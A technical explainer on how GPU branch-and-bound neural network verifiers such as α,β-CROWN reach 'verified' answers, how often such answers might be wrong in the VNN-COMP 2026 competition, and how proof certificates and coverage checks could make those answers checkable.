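# Making the "verified" answers of GPU branch-and-bound neural network verifiers checkable

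## How does a GPU verifier arrive at the answer "verified"?

Neural network verification means trying to prove mathematically that a neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Engineers would like such a proof before a network helps to steer an aircraft, because testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. The set is usually infinite, so a verifier (the program that attempts the proof) cannot run the network on each member. The strongest verifiers of 2026 cut the set into pieces and compute, for each piece, a number that the network's output cannot fall below. They use graphics processors (GPUs) to process thousands of pieces at a time. If all the numbers are high enough, the verifier prints "verified".

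If the requirement fails, the verifier prints an input that violates it, and anyone with a copy of the network can confirm the failure by running that input. A "verified" answer normally comes with no evidence to check. The evidence that the verifier could provide depends on how it reached the answer.

### Networks, properties and counterexamples

The simplest networks alternate two operations. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector. Each entry of the result is one neuron's pre-activation, called z. An activation function is then applied to each z separately. In this field it is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, with a kink wherever some neuron's z crosses zero, and verification would be easy without these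 kinks.

Here is one small enough to follow by hand:

f(x) = 0.6 − ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The example network has one input and two hidden neurons, with pre-activations z1 = x and z2 = x − 0.5. The property to prove is that f(x) > 0 on the whole interval. This is true because the function stays at 0.6 until x = 0, drops to its minimum of 0.1 at x = 0.5, and climbs back to 0.6 at x = 1. Nobody can draw such a graph for a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to prove the property another way.

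A property has two parts, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The most studied case is local robustness, which requires that the predicted class of a correctly classified image never changes when every pixel varies by up to some small ε. The permitted images form a box, with one interval per pixel. The condition involves several outputs at once, but *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu et al., 2020) showed how to reduce it to the sign of a single number. If the condition is c·y > b, where y is the vector of outputs, one appends a last layer that computes c·y − b and checks whether the result is always positive. Conditions joined by "and" or "or" become minima and maxima, which further layers can compute, so "f > 0 on a box" can express these combinations too.

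Tools frame the question as a search for an input that breaks the property. "Sat" (satisfiable) therefore means that such an input exists and the property is violated, while "unsat" means that none exists and the property is verified.

A single input is enough to prove a "violated" answer. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the organisers of this annual contest check such answers by ignoring the outputs that a tool reports and running its input through the network themselves. They could not check a "verified" answer with a single run, because, as Bunel and colleagues stress, the task is to prove that no counterexample can exist, which is a much stronger result than failing to find one. For ReLU networks the decision problem is NP-complete, so we should expect the work to grow exponentially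 on some instances for any method that always reaches an answer.

### Bounding the output

A verifier can answer "verified" without computing the exact minimum of f, as long as it finds a number above zero that is certainly below that minimum.

The crudest way to get a lower bound is to push intervals forward through the layers. In the example, x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The worst combination gives 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4, but no input produces it, because the first neuron subtracts a full 1 only at x = 1, where the second neuron adds 1 back. Interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both neurons depend on the same x, and the resulting looseness compounds in deep networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) measured this effect as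 a by-product of spreading a verifier over two GPUs, which required plain intervals for some of the hidden neurons. On a digit-recognition network with four layers of 256 neurons, the lower bound moved by 5.64. With six layers it moved by 792, which made it useless, although both bounds were still correct.

Instead of a fixed number, linear bound propagation carries a linear function of the input x that stays below f everywhere on the box. It handles linear layers exactly, but not ReLUs. How it handles each ReLU depends on the range [l, u] in which that ReLU's pre-activation can lie.

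If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and ReLU(z) is simply z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and ReLU(z) is 0. Such neurons are stable, and they cost nothing in accuracy. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, and the verifier traps its ReLU between two straight lines:

- Above it runs the chord from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u), that is u(z − l)/(u − l). The ReLU curve bends upwards, so it never rises above this chord.
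- Below it runs the line αz, for some slope α between 0 and 1. For positive z, αz is at most z. For negative z, it is at most 0. The line is therefore valid for every α in that range, and the verifier may pick whichever helps most.

To bound f from below, the verifier bounds each term from below, so the line it substitutes for a ReLU depends on the sign of that neuron's coefficient. It uses the lower line if the coefficient is positive and the chord if it is negative. The calculation for the example follows.

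1. The ranges are −1 ≤ z1 ≤ 1 and −1.5 ≤ z2 ≤ 0.5. Both neurons are unstable.
2. ReLU(z1) has coefficient −1, so the chord replaces it: (x + 1)/2.
3. ReLU(z2) has coefficient +2, so the lower line replaces it: α(x − 0.5).
4. Collecting terms gives f(x) ≥ (0.1 − α) + (2α − 0.5)·x.
5. A linear function on an interval is smallest at one of the ends. The bound is therefore 0.1 − α − |2α − 0.5|.

At α = 0 this equals −0.4, no better than the interval bound. It rises steadily to −0.15 at α = 0.25, where the slope in x is zero, then falls quickly to −2.4 at α = 1. The best lower bound is therefore −0.15, although the function never goes below 0.1. This result neither proves nor disproves the property, because the two straight lines lower the bound by more than the 0.1 margin.

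In a deeper network, the same substitution runs backwards from the output, layer by layer, to the input. With many inputs, the last step treats each coordinate separately, taking the lower end of its interval where the coefficient is positive and the upper end where it is negative. The ranges of z1 and z2 were obvious in the example, but for a neuron several layers in, the verifier has to compute the range first. It typically does this by treating that neuron as the output and running the same procedure on the layers before it. These ranges are called intermediate bounds. The chord depends on them directly, so a wrong intermediate bound can invalidate everything after it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from the team behind the best-known verifier of this type, reports that a backward pass is fast, taking about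 as much computation as a gradient.

### Splitting the problem

When the bound is too weak, the verifier makes the problem smaller. On a smaller set the ranges [l, u] shrink, some unstable neurons become stable, and the chords of the others sit closer to the curve. Branch and bound is the systematic version of this. Li and colleagues give the loop in a form that fits in a few lines:

1. Start with a stack that holds one case, the whole box.
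2. Take a batch of cases off the stack and compute a lower bound on f for each.
3. Throw away every case whose bound is positive. Split each of the others in two and put both halves on the stack.
4. Repeat. When the stack is empty, return "verified".

The cases form a tree, with the original problem at the root. The leaves are the cases that the verifier closed because their bounds proved the property. In the example, the root bound is −0.15, so the verifier cuts the problem at x = 0. On the left half, both neurons are off and f is exactly 0.6. On the right half, only the second neuron is still unstable, and with a suitable α the bound is also above zero. Both halves are therefore leaves, and the property holds.

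The whole process is sound if the bound on each case is sound and the cases together make up the original set. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calls it straightforward that soundness follows from the first condition, but this takes the second for granted. The second condition holds on paper, but in a running program it depends on correct bookkeeping. Step 3 discards each case as soon as its bound is good enough, so the verifier returns "verified" when the stack is empty, and the stack would also end up empty if a bug had lost half the cases.

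Real tools run this loop as part of a longer pipeline. In the pipeline Li and colleagues describe, the tool first uses a gradient-based attack to search for a violating input. If the attack fails, the tool tries a single bound on the whole box. If that bound is not enough, it starts splitting the box and runs further attacks on the smaller cases. If time runs out before the tool reaches a result, the answer is "unknown".

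There are two ways to split a case, and they leave behind different kinds of leaf.

**Splitting the input** cuts the box in two along one coordinate. The simplest rule halves the longest edge. A better rule, which Li and colleagues say they often prefer, picks the coordinate with the largest product of edge length and the absolute value of its coefficient in the current linear bound, since that coordinate contributes most to the bound's variation. Each half is again a box, so it is easy to write down and compare with its neighbours. This works well for controllers with a handful of inputs, but a small colour image from the CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of one has little effect.

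**Splitting on a neuron's sign** takes an unstable neuron and considers z ≥ 0 and z < 0 separately. In each case that ReLU becomes exactly linear and no longer needs its two lines. With n unstable neurons, the tree has at most 2ⁿ leaves. That is too many to check for a real network, but the verifier usually needs only a small fraction of them. In the toy example, splitting on z1 cuts the interval at x = 0, and splitting on z2 cuts it at 0.5. The drawback is that for a neuron deep inside an image classifier, the inputs with z ≥ 0 form an irregular region. The verifier doesn't write this region out explicitly and instead stores the original box plus a list of signs.

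The loop suits a GPU because every case goes through the same matrix multiplications, with only the ranges, slopes and signs differing, so the verifier can stack the cases and bound them in one pass. Older branch-and-bound tools called a linear programming solver for each case, a general-purpose optimiser that gives fairly tight bounds but parallelises badly. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches under the same splitting rule on 100 robustness properties of a small image classifier. The solver-based tool averaged 1,021 branches and 2,368 seconds per property, and timed out on 36% of them. The GPU method averaged about 510,000 branches in 226 seconds, with 6% timeouts. It finished sooner despite its looser bounds because it processed more than 2,000 branches per second, while the solver-based tool processed roughly one every two seconds.

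Batches have since grown. Xu and colleagues worked with 200 to 400 cases at once, while Li and colleagues mention tens of thousands, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin up to hundreds of thousands. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that, at that scale, the α values of the individual neurons fill the GPU's memory before the network's weights do. A single "verified" can therefore depend on hundreds of thousands of small proofs, each with its own set of adjustable numbers.

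### What α,β-CROWN consists of

The tool that most of this describes is α,β-CROWN, developed by a team now based at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Its name records its history:

- **CROWN** is the backward pass with two lines per ReLU, in its original form with a fixed rule for choosing the lower slope.
- **auto_LiRPA** is the software library that extends this pass from plain layered networks to almost any computation one can draw as a graph, including transformers and functions such as the sine.
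- **α-CROWN**, from Xu and colleagues, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent. Better slopes also tighten the intermediate bounds, and for that reason the result can beat a linear programming solver that has to take those bounds as fixed.
- **β-CROWN**, from Wang and colleagues, lets the bound make use of the sign conditions that neuron splits introduce, by giving each condition an adjustable weight β.

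Some combinations of signs are contradictory, so no input satisfies them. α-CROWN cannot detect this on its own, so Xu and colleagues had to call a linear programming solver once 12,000 cases had accumulated. With β-CROWN, the GPU method can detect these contradictions without that solver.

The developers have kept adding to the tool. GCP-CROWN and BICCOS supply cuts, which are extra linear inequalities that tighten the bounds. GenBaB extends splitting to activation functions other than ReLU. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) adds a way to shrink cases with linear constraints. For some smaller networks the tool uses Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, so the answer does not always come from the GPU.

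As of late 2026 it is still the leading tool, though its lead is now small. It has won VNN-COMP every year since 2021. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 edition it scored 2,344.0 points in the regular track, against 2,278.6 for the runner-up, Vibecheck from Stony Brook University, and 600.0 against 574.0 in the extended track. MathWorks also offers a MATLAB interface to it and demonstrates it on a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks.

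### Certificates, checkers and the trusted base

In the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 problems. For 1,182 of them, it returned a counterexample that the organisers could run. The other 1,982 answers (63%) were "verified", and the competition does not require evidence for them. Ladner and colleagues name proofs of such answers as a longer-term goal.

The evidence would be a certificate, which is data the verifier writes so that another program, the checker, can confirm the answer. The checker reads the certificate, the network and the property, then accepts or rejects. It does no searching, so it can be far smaller and slower than the verifier and still be useful. For a branch-and-bound proof, it would have to confirm that the leaves together contain every input in the original box (coverage) and that the bound on each leaf is valid and positive.

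A few tools already produce some form of certificate. alabsystems' *ny*, a new verifier in the style of α,β-CROWN, can write one for fully connected ReLU networks with up to 8,192 hidden neurons. It recomputes the CROWN bound in exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers, and a separate checker replays the result. *ny*'s competition mode turns certificates off to verify as many problems as possible.

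A certificate shrinks the trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for the answer to imply the property. For a bare "verified" from a GPU tool, the trusted base is nearly the whole system: the code that reads the network and the property, the linear bounds for every type of operation, the bookkeeping of the stack, PyTorch and CUDA, and, on some problems, Gurobi. It also includes the assumption that rounding errors, in arithmetic that often uses only 32 bits per number, never pushed a bound from just below zero to just above it. With a certificate, the trusted base is only the checker, the machine it runs on and the mathematics behind its rules. A bug in the verifier can still prevent an answer, because the checker will reject a faulty certificate, but it can no longer cause a false property to be accepted as "verified".

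## How often is a "verified" answer wrong, and who would notice?

Nobody knows how often a "verified" answer is wrong. The published results of VNN-COMP 2026 contain no evidence of a false one among α,β-CROWN's 1,982 "verified" answers in the regular track, but the organisers could only catch a false "verified" if a competing tool found a counterexample. Often no tool finds one on the hardest problems, where a proof is most valuable.

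### How the competition scores an answer

A correct answer, whether "verified" or "violated", earns 10 points. A wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" scores zero. A tool that guessed "verified" whenever it could not find an answer would still gain points overall from those guesses if the organisers showed fewer than one in 16 of them to be wrong.

For most problems the organisers don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, Ladner and colleagues place the burden of proof on the tool that claims a violation. If its counterexample passes their check, every "verified" on that problem is wrong. If no tool submits a valid counterexample, every "verified" counts as correct, even if it came from a bug. The rule is sensible, but the chance of catching a wrong "verified" depends on how well the other tools search for counterexamples.

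### The errors of 2026

The organisers counted 1,135 incorrect results in the regular track:

| Tool | Incorrect results | "Verified" answers counted as correct | Where the errors occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 1,639 | 86 in safeNLP, 8 in SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 683 | 54 in safeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 544 | SAT ReLU |
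| ACT | 10 | 799 | 7 in a distribution-shift benchmark, 3 in aircraft collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | 204 | image generation |
| CORA | 1 | 878 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 | SoundnessBench |

These totals mix false "verified" answers with "violated" answers whose counterexample was missing or invalid. The detailed results mark each error with a cross but omit the tool's answer, which we can work out in some cases.

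α,β-CROWN's one error is such a case. The organisers list the correct answer to that problem as unknown. If the tool had said "verified", only a valid counterexample could have made it wrong, and the problem would then count as violated. So α,β-CROWN must have reported a violation and submitted an input that failed the check.

Agate made 955 errors, but the organisers accepted none of its counterexamples. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug made them invalid. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, made at least two of its three collision-avoidance errors by reporting violations that don't exist. It found 46 of the 47 real violations, so at most one of its errors could have been on a violated property.

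NeuralSAT is harder to judge. safeNLP has 1,080 problems about small text classifiers, and the property holds in 418 of them. NeuralSAT correctly verified 390 of those, so at least 58 of its 86 errors were on violated properties, where it either gave a false "verified" or submitted a bad counterexample. Bad counterexamples may explain many of these errors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same version of NeuralSAT's code, which came second that year, and the organisers have since tightened their numerical checks on counterexamples. The organisers publish the raw result files for every tool, and these should show how many of the errors were false "verified" answers.

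SobolBox's two errors are the most likely false "verified" answers in the table. Both were on properties for which other tools found counterexamples. SobolBox searches for counterexamples by evaluating the network at many inputs and refining the most promising ones with an optimiser. It answers "verified" if the worst outputs it finds satisfy the property, but failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. The developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

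Two of SobolBox's "verified" answers were wrong. The other 204 all counted as correct, and α,β-CROWN verified at least 195 of the same properties. A tool can evidently be right about 200 times without proving anything, so a clean record in the competition is weak evidence that a tool's proofs are valid.

### Answers that no competitor could contradict

One 2026 benchmark has 200 problems on the robustness of two vision transformers, which are image classifiers that use attention layers, as language models do. α,β-CROWN verified 123 of the problems and Vibecheck verified 111, while ACT answered "verified" on all 200. ACT therefore received the full 100 points for the benchmark, and α,β-CROWN's score dropped to 61.5.

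ACT may have a better method for transformers, but on a benchmark of more conventional image classifiers it verified only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN verified 127. Nobody submitted a counterexample on the transformers, so all 200 answers stand. Nobody was likely to submit one, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, had removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. The team warns that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers.

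In 2023 another verifier, Marabou, also reported 100% on the vision-transformer benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Marabou's answers later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. That doesn't show that ACT is wrong, but the scoring rule would treat a breakthrough and a bug the same way.

### Benchmarks with known answers

One remedy is to build problems whose answers are known beforehand. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester did this in SAT ReLU by translating 3-SAT formulas into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and it is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 100 variables, and encoded each as a network with one hidden layer.

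The inputs are the variables, each ranging from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A single neuron can represent the clause above:

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

For inputs of exactly 0 or 1, each clause's term is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Subtracting all these terms from 1 gives an output that reaches 1 only if every clause is true. To exclude fractional inputs, a second output becomes positive whenever some variable lies strictly between 0 and 1. For one variable x, this output can be ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The counterexamples are then exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula. If a tool answers "verified" for a satisfiable formula, we know the answer is wrong even if no other tool finds a satisfying assignment.

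α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, got all 100 right in 2026. The errors by SuperSimple and CORA were on satisfiable formulas, so they could be false proofs. For SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, I think bad counterexamples are likelier, because its gradient-based search moves through fractional values and can stop just short of 0 or 1.

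SAT ReLU tests verifiers only on fully connected layers and ReLUs. SoundnessBench covers more types of network. To build it, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks of nine designs to contain counterexamples that are hard to find. For each of ten inputs per network, they chose a random point near the edge of the permitted box and trained the network to misclassify it but resist attacks in the rest of the box. They aimed for the wrong class to win by only about 0.01, because a larger lead made the point easier to find. Finally, they attacked the networks with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, plus a second suite of attacks, and discarded every counterexample that these exposed, leaving 206.

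They then ran four verifiers, including two versions of Marabou, for up to 100 seconds per problem. None gave a false "verified" on the ordinary ReLU networks, whether fully connected or convolutional. The failures came from less common components:

- **Average pooling.** This layer replaces each small window of an image with its mean. On one such network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN answered "verified" for all nine when it split on neurons and for six when it split the input. NeuralSAT did so for nine and three.
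- **Vision transformers and tanh.** The 2023 version of Marabou gave false "verified" answers for 19 of 20 problems on transformers. It did the same for all ten on one network with the tanh activation function.

The pooling failures all came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library both tools use to compute bounds. It computed them as if the pooling window always moved by exactly its own width, so the bounds were wrong, without any warning, when the window moved by a different amount. The developers have fixed the bug. With neuron splitting, both tools gave all nine false answers because they shared the faulty code, so agreement between verifiers can be misleading. The cause of Marabou's failures is still unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi. Rounding can also lead to wrong answers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes backdoors that exploit rounding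 and that tools such as MIPVerify missed.

Zhou and colleagues tested how well SoundnessBench catches bugs by planting some in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One bug made the tools lose a random share of the new cases at every round of splitting, a bookkeeping failure that breaks coverage. On the four networks they tried, no false "verified" appeared until the share reached 38 to 45%, depending on the network and the tool, so a verifier that lost a third of its new cases could have passed. Another bug, which shrank the input box and the intermediate bounds, went undetected until the shrinkage reached 26 to 50%. One likely reason the benchmark missed smaller errors is that the verifiers often time out on these networks, and a run that times out can't produce a false "verified".

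The 2026 competition used a newer SoundnessBench with 60 problems on two networks. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of them and Vibecheck for 39, so the counterexamples are no longer very well hidden from the best tools. NeuralSAT's eight errors were all on problems with a valid counterexample, so they may be false proofs.

### A verifier written by an AI agent

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning built by telling an AI model what the software should do instead of writing the code by hand. It gave 1,947 "verified" answers in the regular track and received no penalties. On SoundnessBench it scored higher than α,β-CROWN because it avoided the one invalid counterexample.

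People usually trust a verifier partly because experts wrote it and other experts can read it. These reasons are weaker when an AI agent wrote most of the code, since nobody may know why each line is there. An independent expert could still audit Vibecheck, but if a competitive verifier can be produced in two months, we should expect more of them than experts have time to audit.

I don't think reading the code was ever a very strong safeguard, though. People wrote auto_LiRPA, its source code is public, and two leading verifiers relied on it, but the pooling bug was only exposed by a network with a planted counterexample. An audit also goes out of date when the code changes. The α,β-CROWN team, for example, maintains a separate version for the competition and tells users to use the main version for anything else. Even a perfect competition record would therefore come from slightly different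 code than most people run.

With a certificate, it would matter much less who or what wrote the verifier. Vibecheck's zero penalties and SobolBox's 204 correct answers are no substitute for one, because the competition checks whether anyone has refuted an answer but does not check the proof.

Ladner and colleagues plan to explore scoring the tools against the right answer on problems where it is known in advance, so that catching a false "verified" would no longer require a competitor's counterexample. If they reach their longer-term goal of requiring proofs, ACT will have to support all 200 of its answers on the vision transformers with evidence the organisers can check.

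## How can a checker confirm that the cases leave nothing out?

Coverage, the requirement that every input lies in at least one leaf, takes little computation to check if the verifier recorded how it split the cases. Without that record, checking coverage can be as hard as verification itself in the worst case.

### The theorem behind every certificate

Let X be the set of inputs in the property, and let D1, …, Dn be the leaves, each a set of inputs.

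**Theorem.** Suppose that (a) every x in X belongs to at least one leaf, and (b) for each leaf Di, f(x) > 0 for every x in both X and Di. Then f(x) > 0 for every x in X.

**Proof.** Take any x in X. By (a), some leaf Di contains it. By (b), f(x) > 0.

The theorem holds even if some leaves overlap, extend outside X or contain no inputs. It also doesn't matter how the verifier chose its splits or found its bounds.

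Papers on branch and bound often take condition (a) for granted. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, describes the method as partitioning the input set or the network's activations, and the word "partitioning" already assumes (a). A checker has to confirm four things:

1. The root of the search contains every input in X.
2. Every input in the root lies in some leaf.
3. The bound on each leaf is valid for every input in that leaf.
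4. Each of these bounds is above zero.

The first item can fail before the search begins. Kaulen and colleagues note that a competition property may allow several input boxes, in which case each box needs its own root. Reading a box from a file can also change it. If a pixel's range starts at 0.1, the nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about 0.1000000015, and a box that starts there omits the inputs between the two values. The checker should read the limits as exact fractions, or round lower limits down and upper limits up.

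Items 2 and 3 must refer to the same leaves. If the record describes a leaf as [0, 1] but the verifier computed its bound on [0.5, 1], each item can pass its own check even though the proof doesn't cover [0, 0.5). The checker should work out each leaf from the record of splits and test the bound on that set. If a certificate also stores a leaf's signs next to its bound, as in *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), the checker must compare them with the recorded splits.

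A tree reduces item 2 to many small checks. If each inner node's children together contain all of its inputs, then the leaves together contain all of the root's inputs. We can follow any input from the root to a child that contains it, then to a child of that child that contains it, and so on. Because the tree is finite, this path ends at a leaf that contains the input.

### Splits on a neuron's sign

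For any input, a neuron's pre-activation z is a real number, so either z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0. If an inner node has one child for each side, and both children refer to the same neuron, together they cover all the parent's inputs. The checker can confirm this by visiting each node once and comparing neuron indices and signs, without reading any weights or doing arithmetic. A tree with n leaves has n − 1 such splits, so the work is proportional to the number of leaves.

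Proofs for the verifier Marabou already have this shape. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), each inner node of the proof tree is a case split, and each leaf holds the proof for its case. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the proof tree as a replica of the search tree that the verifier builds as it runs. The tree can still be enormous. If every true property had a short proof of any kind, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt.

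The checker has to confirm that the two children constrain the same neuron and have opposite signs. If a node in the example has the children z2 ≥ 0 and z1 ≤ 0, the signs are opposite, but the children cover only x ≥ 0.5 and x ≤ 0, which leaves out the inputs between 0 and 0.5. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) defines a data type for proof trees that rules out some malformed trees automatically, but its checker still has to compare the splits with the network's ReLUs. At least one child must also include zero. Otherwise, the children could be z2 > 0 and z2 < 0, which leave out x = 0.5, the input where f is smallest.

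Splitting the example on z2 and then on z1 gives four leaves:

| Leaf | Inputs | Smallest value of f |
|---|---|---|
| z2 ≥ 0, z1 ≥ 0 | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 0.1 |
| z2 ≥ 0, z1 ≤ 0 | none | none |
| z2 ≤ 0, z1 ≥ 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | 0.1 |
| z2 ≤ 0, z1 ≤ 0 | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0.6 |

A bookkeeping bug might delete the leaf z2 ≤ 0, z1 ≥ 0. The point x = 0.5, where f reaches its minimum, would still lie in the leaf z2 ≥ 0, z1 ≥ 0, and x = 0 would still lie in the leaf z2 ≤ 0, z1 ≤ 0. But no leaf would contain the inputs with 0 < x < 0.5. The remaining bounds are all valid, so a checker that examined only the bounds would accept the proof. It would reject the proof if it also read the tree, because the node z2 ≤ 0 would have only one child.

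The property happens to be true in this gap, so the answer would still be right. One more neuron is enough to change that. Consider

g(x) = 0.6 − 5·ReLU(x) + 8·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5).

The function g equals f on all the remaining leaves, but at x = 0.25 it drops to −0.65. If the same leaf is missing, a checker that doesn't test coverage could accept a proof that g is always positive.

The leaf z2 ≥ 0, z1 ≤ 0 has to stay in the tree even though it contains no inputs. A checker can't tell from the signs alone that the two conditions contradict each other, so the verifier has to supply a proof that the leaf is empty.

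### When only a list of leaves survives

A verifier could also log just the leaves, as an unordered list of sign patterns. If p1 stands for "z1 ≥ 0" and p2 for "z2 ≥ 0", each pattern joins such statements, or their negations, with "and". The list covers every combination of signs if and only if joining the patterns with "or" gives a tautology, a formula that is true whatever the truth values of p1, p2 and the rest.

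Checking that the list covers every combination of signs means testing for a tautology, which is hard in general. A combination is not covered if it differs from every pattern in at least one sign. After the deletion above, an uncovered combination must satisfy "not p1 or not p2", "p1 or not p2" and "p1 or p2". The only solution is p1 true and p2 false, which is the deleted leaf.

Checking that the cases leave nothing out is a small satisfiability problem. Conversely, any 3-SAT formula, such as those in the SAT ReLU benchmark, can be turned into a list of three-sign patterns that leaves something out exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A checker that could test every such list quickly could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

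If the list came straight from a tree, the checker can avoid this problem by rebuilding a tree. Every pattern contains the neuron that the verifier split first. The checker looks for any neuron that appears in every pattern, divides the list by that neuron's sign, crosses the neuron out and repeats this on both halves. If either half is empty, the list has a gap.

This stops working once somebody shortens the list. If the bound on a leaf never used one of its signs, a verifier might drop that sign and then delete other leaves that the shorter pattern now contains. The shortened list can still cover every case but not match the leaves of any tree.

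The verifier should therefore log each split as it happens, with the parent, the neuron and the two children. If it logs only leaves, it should at least keep each leaf's signs in the order of the splits, so that the checker can rebuild the tree by matching leaves whose sequences start the same way. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, uses a list of patterns, but its checker tests that the list forms a proper tree before checking any leaf. A verifier may also skip a case because of a conflict it learned from an earlier one, as in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), but the skipped case still needs its own leaf.

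### Splits on the input

An input split cuts a box along one coordinate at some number c. One child keeps the inputs whose coordinate is at most c, and the other keeps those whose coordinate is at least c. Together the children cover the whole parent for any value of c, including a midpoint the GPU has rounded, as long as both use exactly the same c.

Suppose one box ends at 0.5 and its neighbour starts at the next 32-bit number, about 0.00000006 higher. The proof does not cover the real numbers in between, which include more than 500 million that a 64-bit program can represent. This gap can occur if the code stores each box as a centre and a radius and computes the ends separately.

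Li and colleagues define α,β-CROWN's task for every point in a box of real numbers, including those in the gap. A network with 32-bit inputs never receives an input from the gap, but leaving the gap out for that reason would change the property into one about a finite set of inputs.

The simplest remedy is to log the coordinate and the cut point once, at the parent. The checker then starts from the root box and works out both children by copying numbers, without rounding. It only has to reject a cut point that is NaN ("not a number"), a floating-point value that is neither above nor below any number.

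If the log holds only the leaf boxes, checking that each one lies inside the root box does not show that together they cover it. In the example, the boxes [−1, 0] and [0.5, 1] both lie inside the root and have positive bounds of 0.6 and 0.1, but they miss every input between 0 and 0.5, the same gap as before. The check is also unnecessary, because the theorem allows leaves that extend outside the root.

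If the network has a single input, the checker can sort the boxes and look for gaps. Checking an unordered list of boxes over many inputs is at least as hard as checking a list of sign patterns, because each sign can be represented by one half of an input's interval.

If the boxes overlap only at their edges, the checker could add up their volumes instead. In the example, the sum is 1 + 0.5 when it should be 2, so the boxes leave a gap. But the checker would first have to test the boxes for overlaps, and the sum would have to be exact, because a gap of one floating-point step hardly changes it. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou and colleagues) reports a run with 1.1 billion cases for a controller of a simulated quadrotor. Testing every pair of leaves in such a run for overlaps would take more than 10¹⁷ comparisons, while checking a tree takes one pass.

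### Split points for other activation functions

ReLU's only kink is at zero, so that is the only sensible place to split it. For curved functions such as the sine, splitting at other points can help because the two bounding lines fit better over a shorter range. GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles such functions, allows any split points and any number of branches. In an early version of the method, Shi, Jin and colleagues mainly cut a neuron's range into three equal parts (*Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound*). A sine neuron with −2.5 ≤ z ≤ 3 is then split at −2/3 and 7/6.

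Neither number has an exact binary form, so the verifier approximates both. As with input splits, this is harmless if neighbouring branches use exactly the same approximation.

The outer ends need more care. The branches [−2.5, −2/3], [−2/3, 7/6] and [7/6, 3] contain every input only if z stays between −2.5 and 3, so a wrong intermediate bound would leave some inputs uncovered. It is safer to define the branches as z ≤ −2/3, −2/3 ≤ z ≤ 7/6 and z ≥ 7/6, which together contain every real number. The constraints that Shi and colleagues add to each branch already have this form. The limits −2.5 and 3 then matter only for the bound on each leaf, and the checker has to test them there.

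The verifier can split the same neuron again at another point, so a leaf becomes a list of inequalities such as z ≤ s instead of a list of signs, and the number of neurons no longer limits the depth of the tree. In some networks, one value also feeds several nonlinear functions, and the verifier can split either factor of a product. Coverage doesn't depend on which functions use a value, so the log should name the value that the verifier split and give the split points in order.

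### Boxes that shrink

α,β-CROWN also shrinks boxes without splitting them, a technique that Zhou and colleagues call domain clipping. The children may then no longer add up to their parent, so the certificate has to justify every part that the verifier removed.

In some cases, the verifier has already proved the property on the removed part. Even when the bound on a box is too weak, bound propagation has produced a linear function that stays below f on the whole box. Wherever that function is positive, f is positive too. With α = 0, the example gives f(x) ≥ 0.1 − 0.5x. The worst value of this line is −0.4, but it is positive for every x < 0.2, so the verifier can clip the box to [0.2, 1]. On the smaller box z1 is always on, and setting α = 0.5 for z2 gives

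f(x) ≥ 0.6 − x + 2·0.5·(x − 0.5) = 0.1.

This proves the property without any split. The slope α = 0.25 gave the best bound on the full interval, but it would not have helped here because its line is flat at −0.15.

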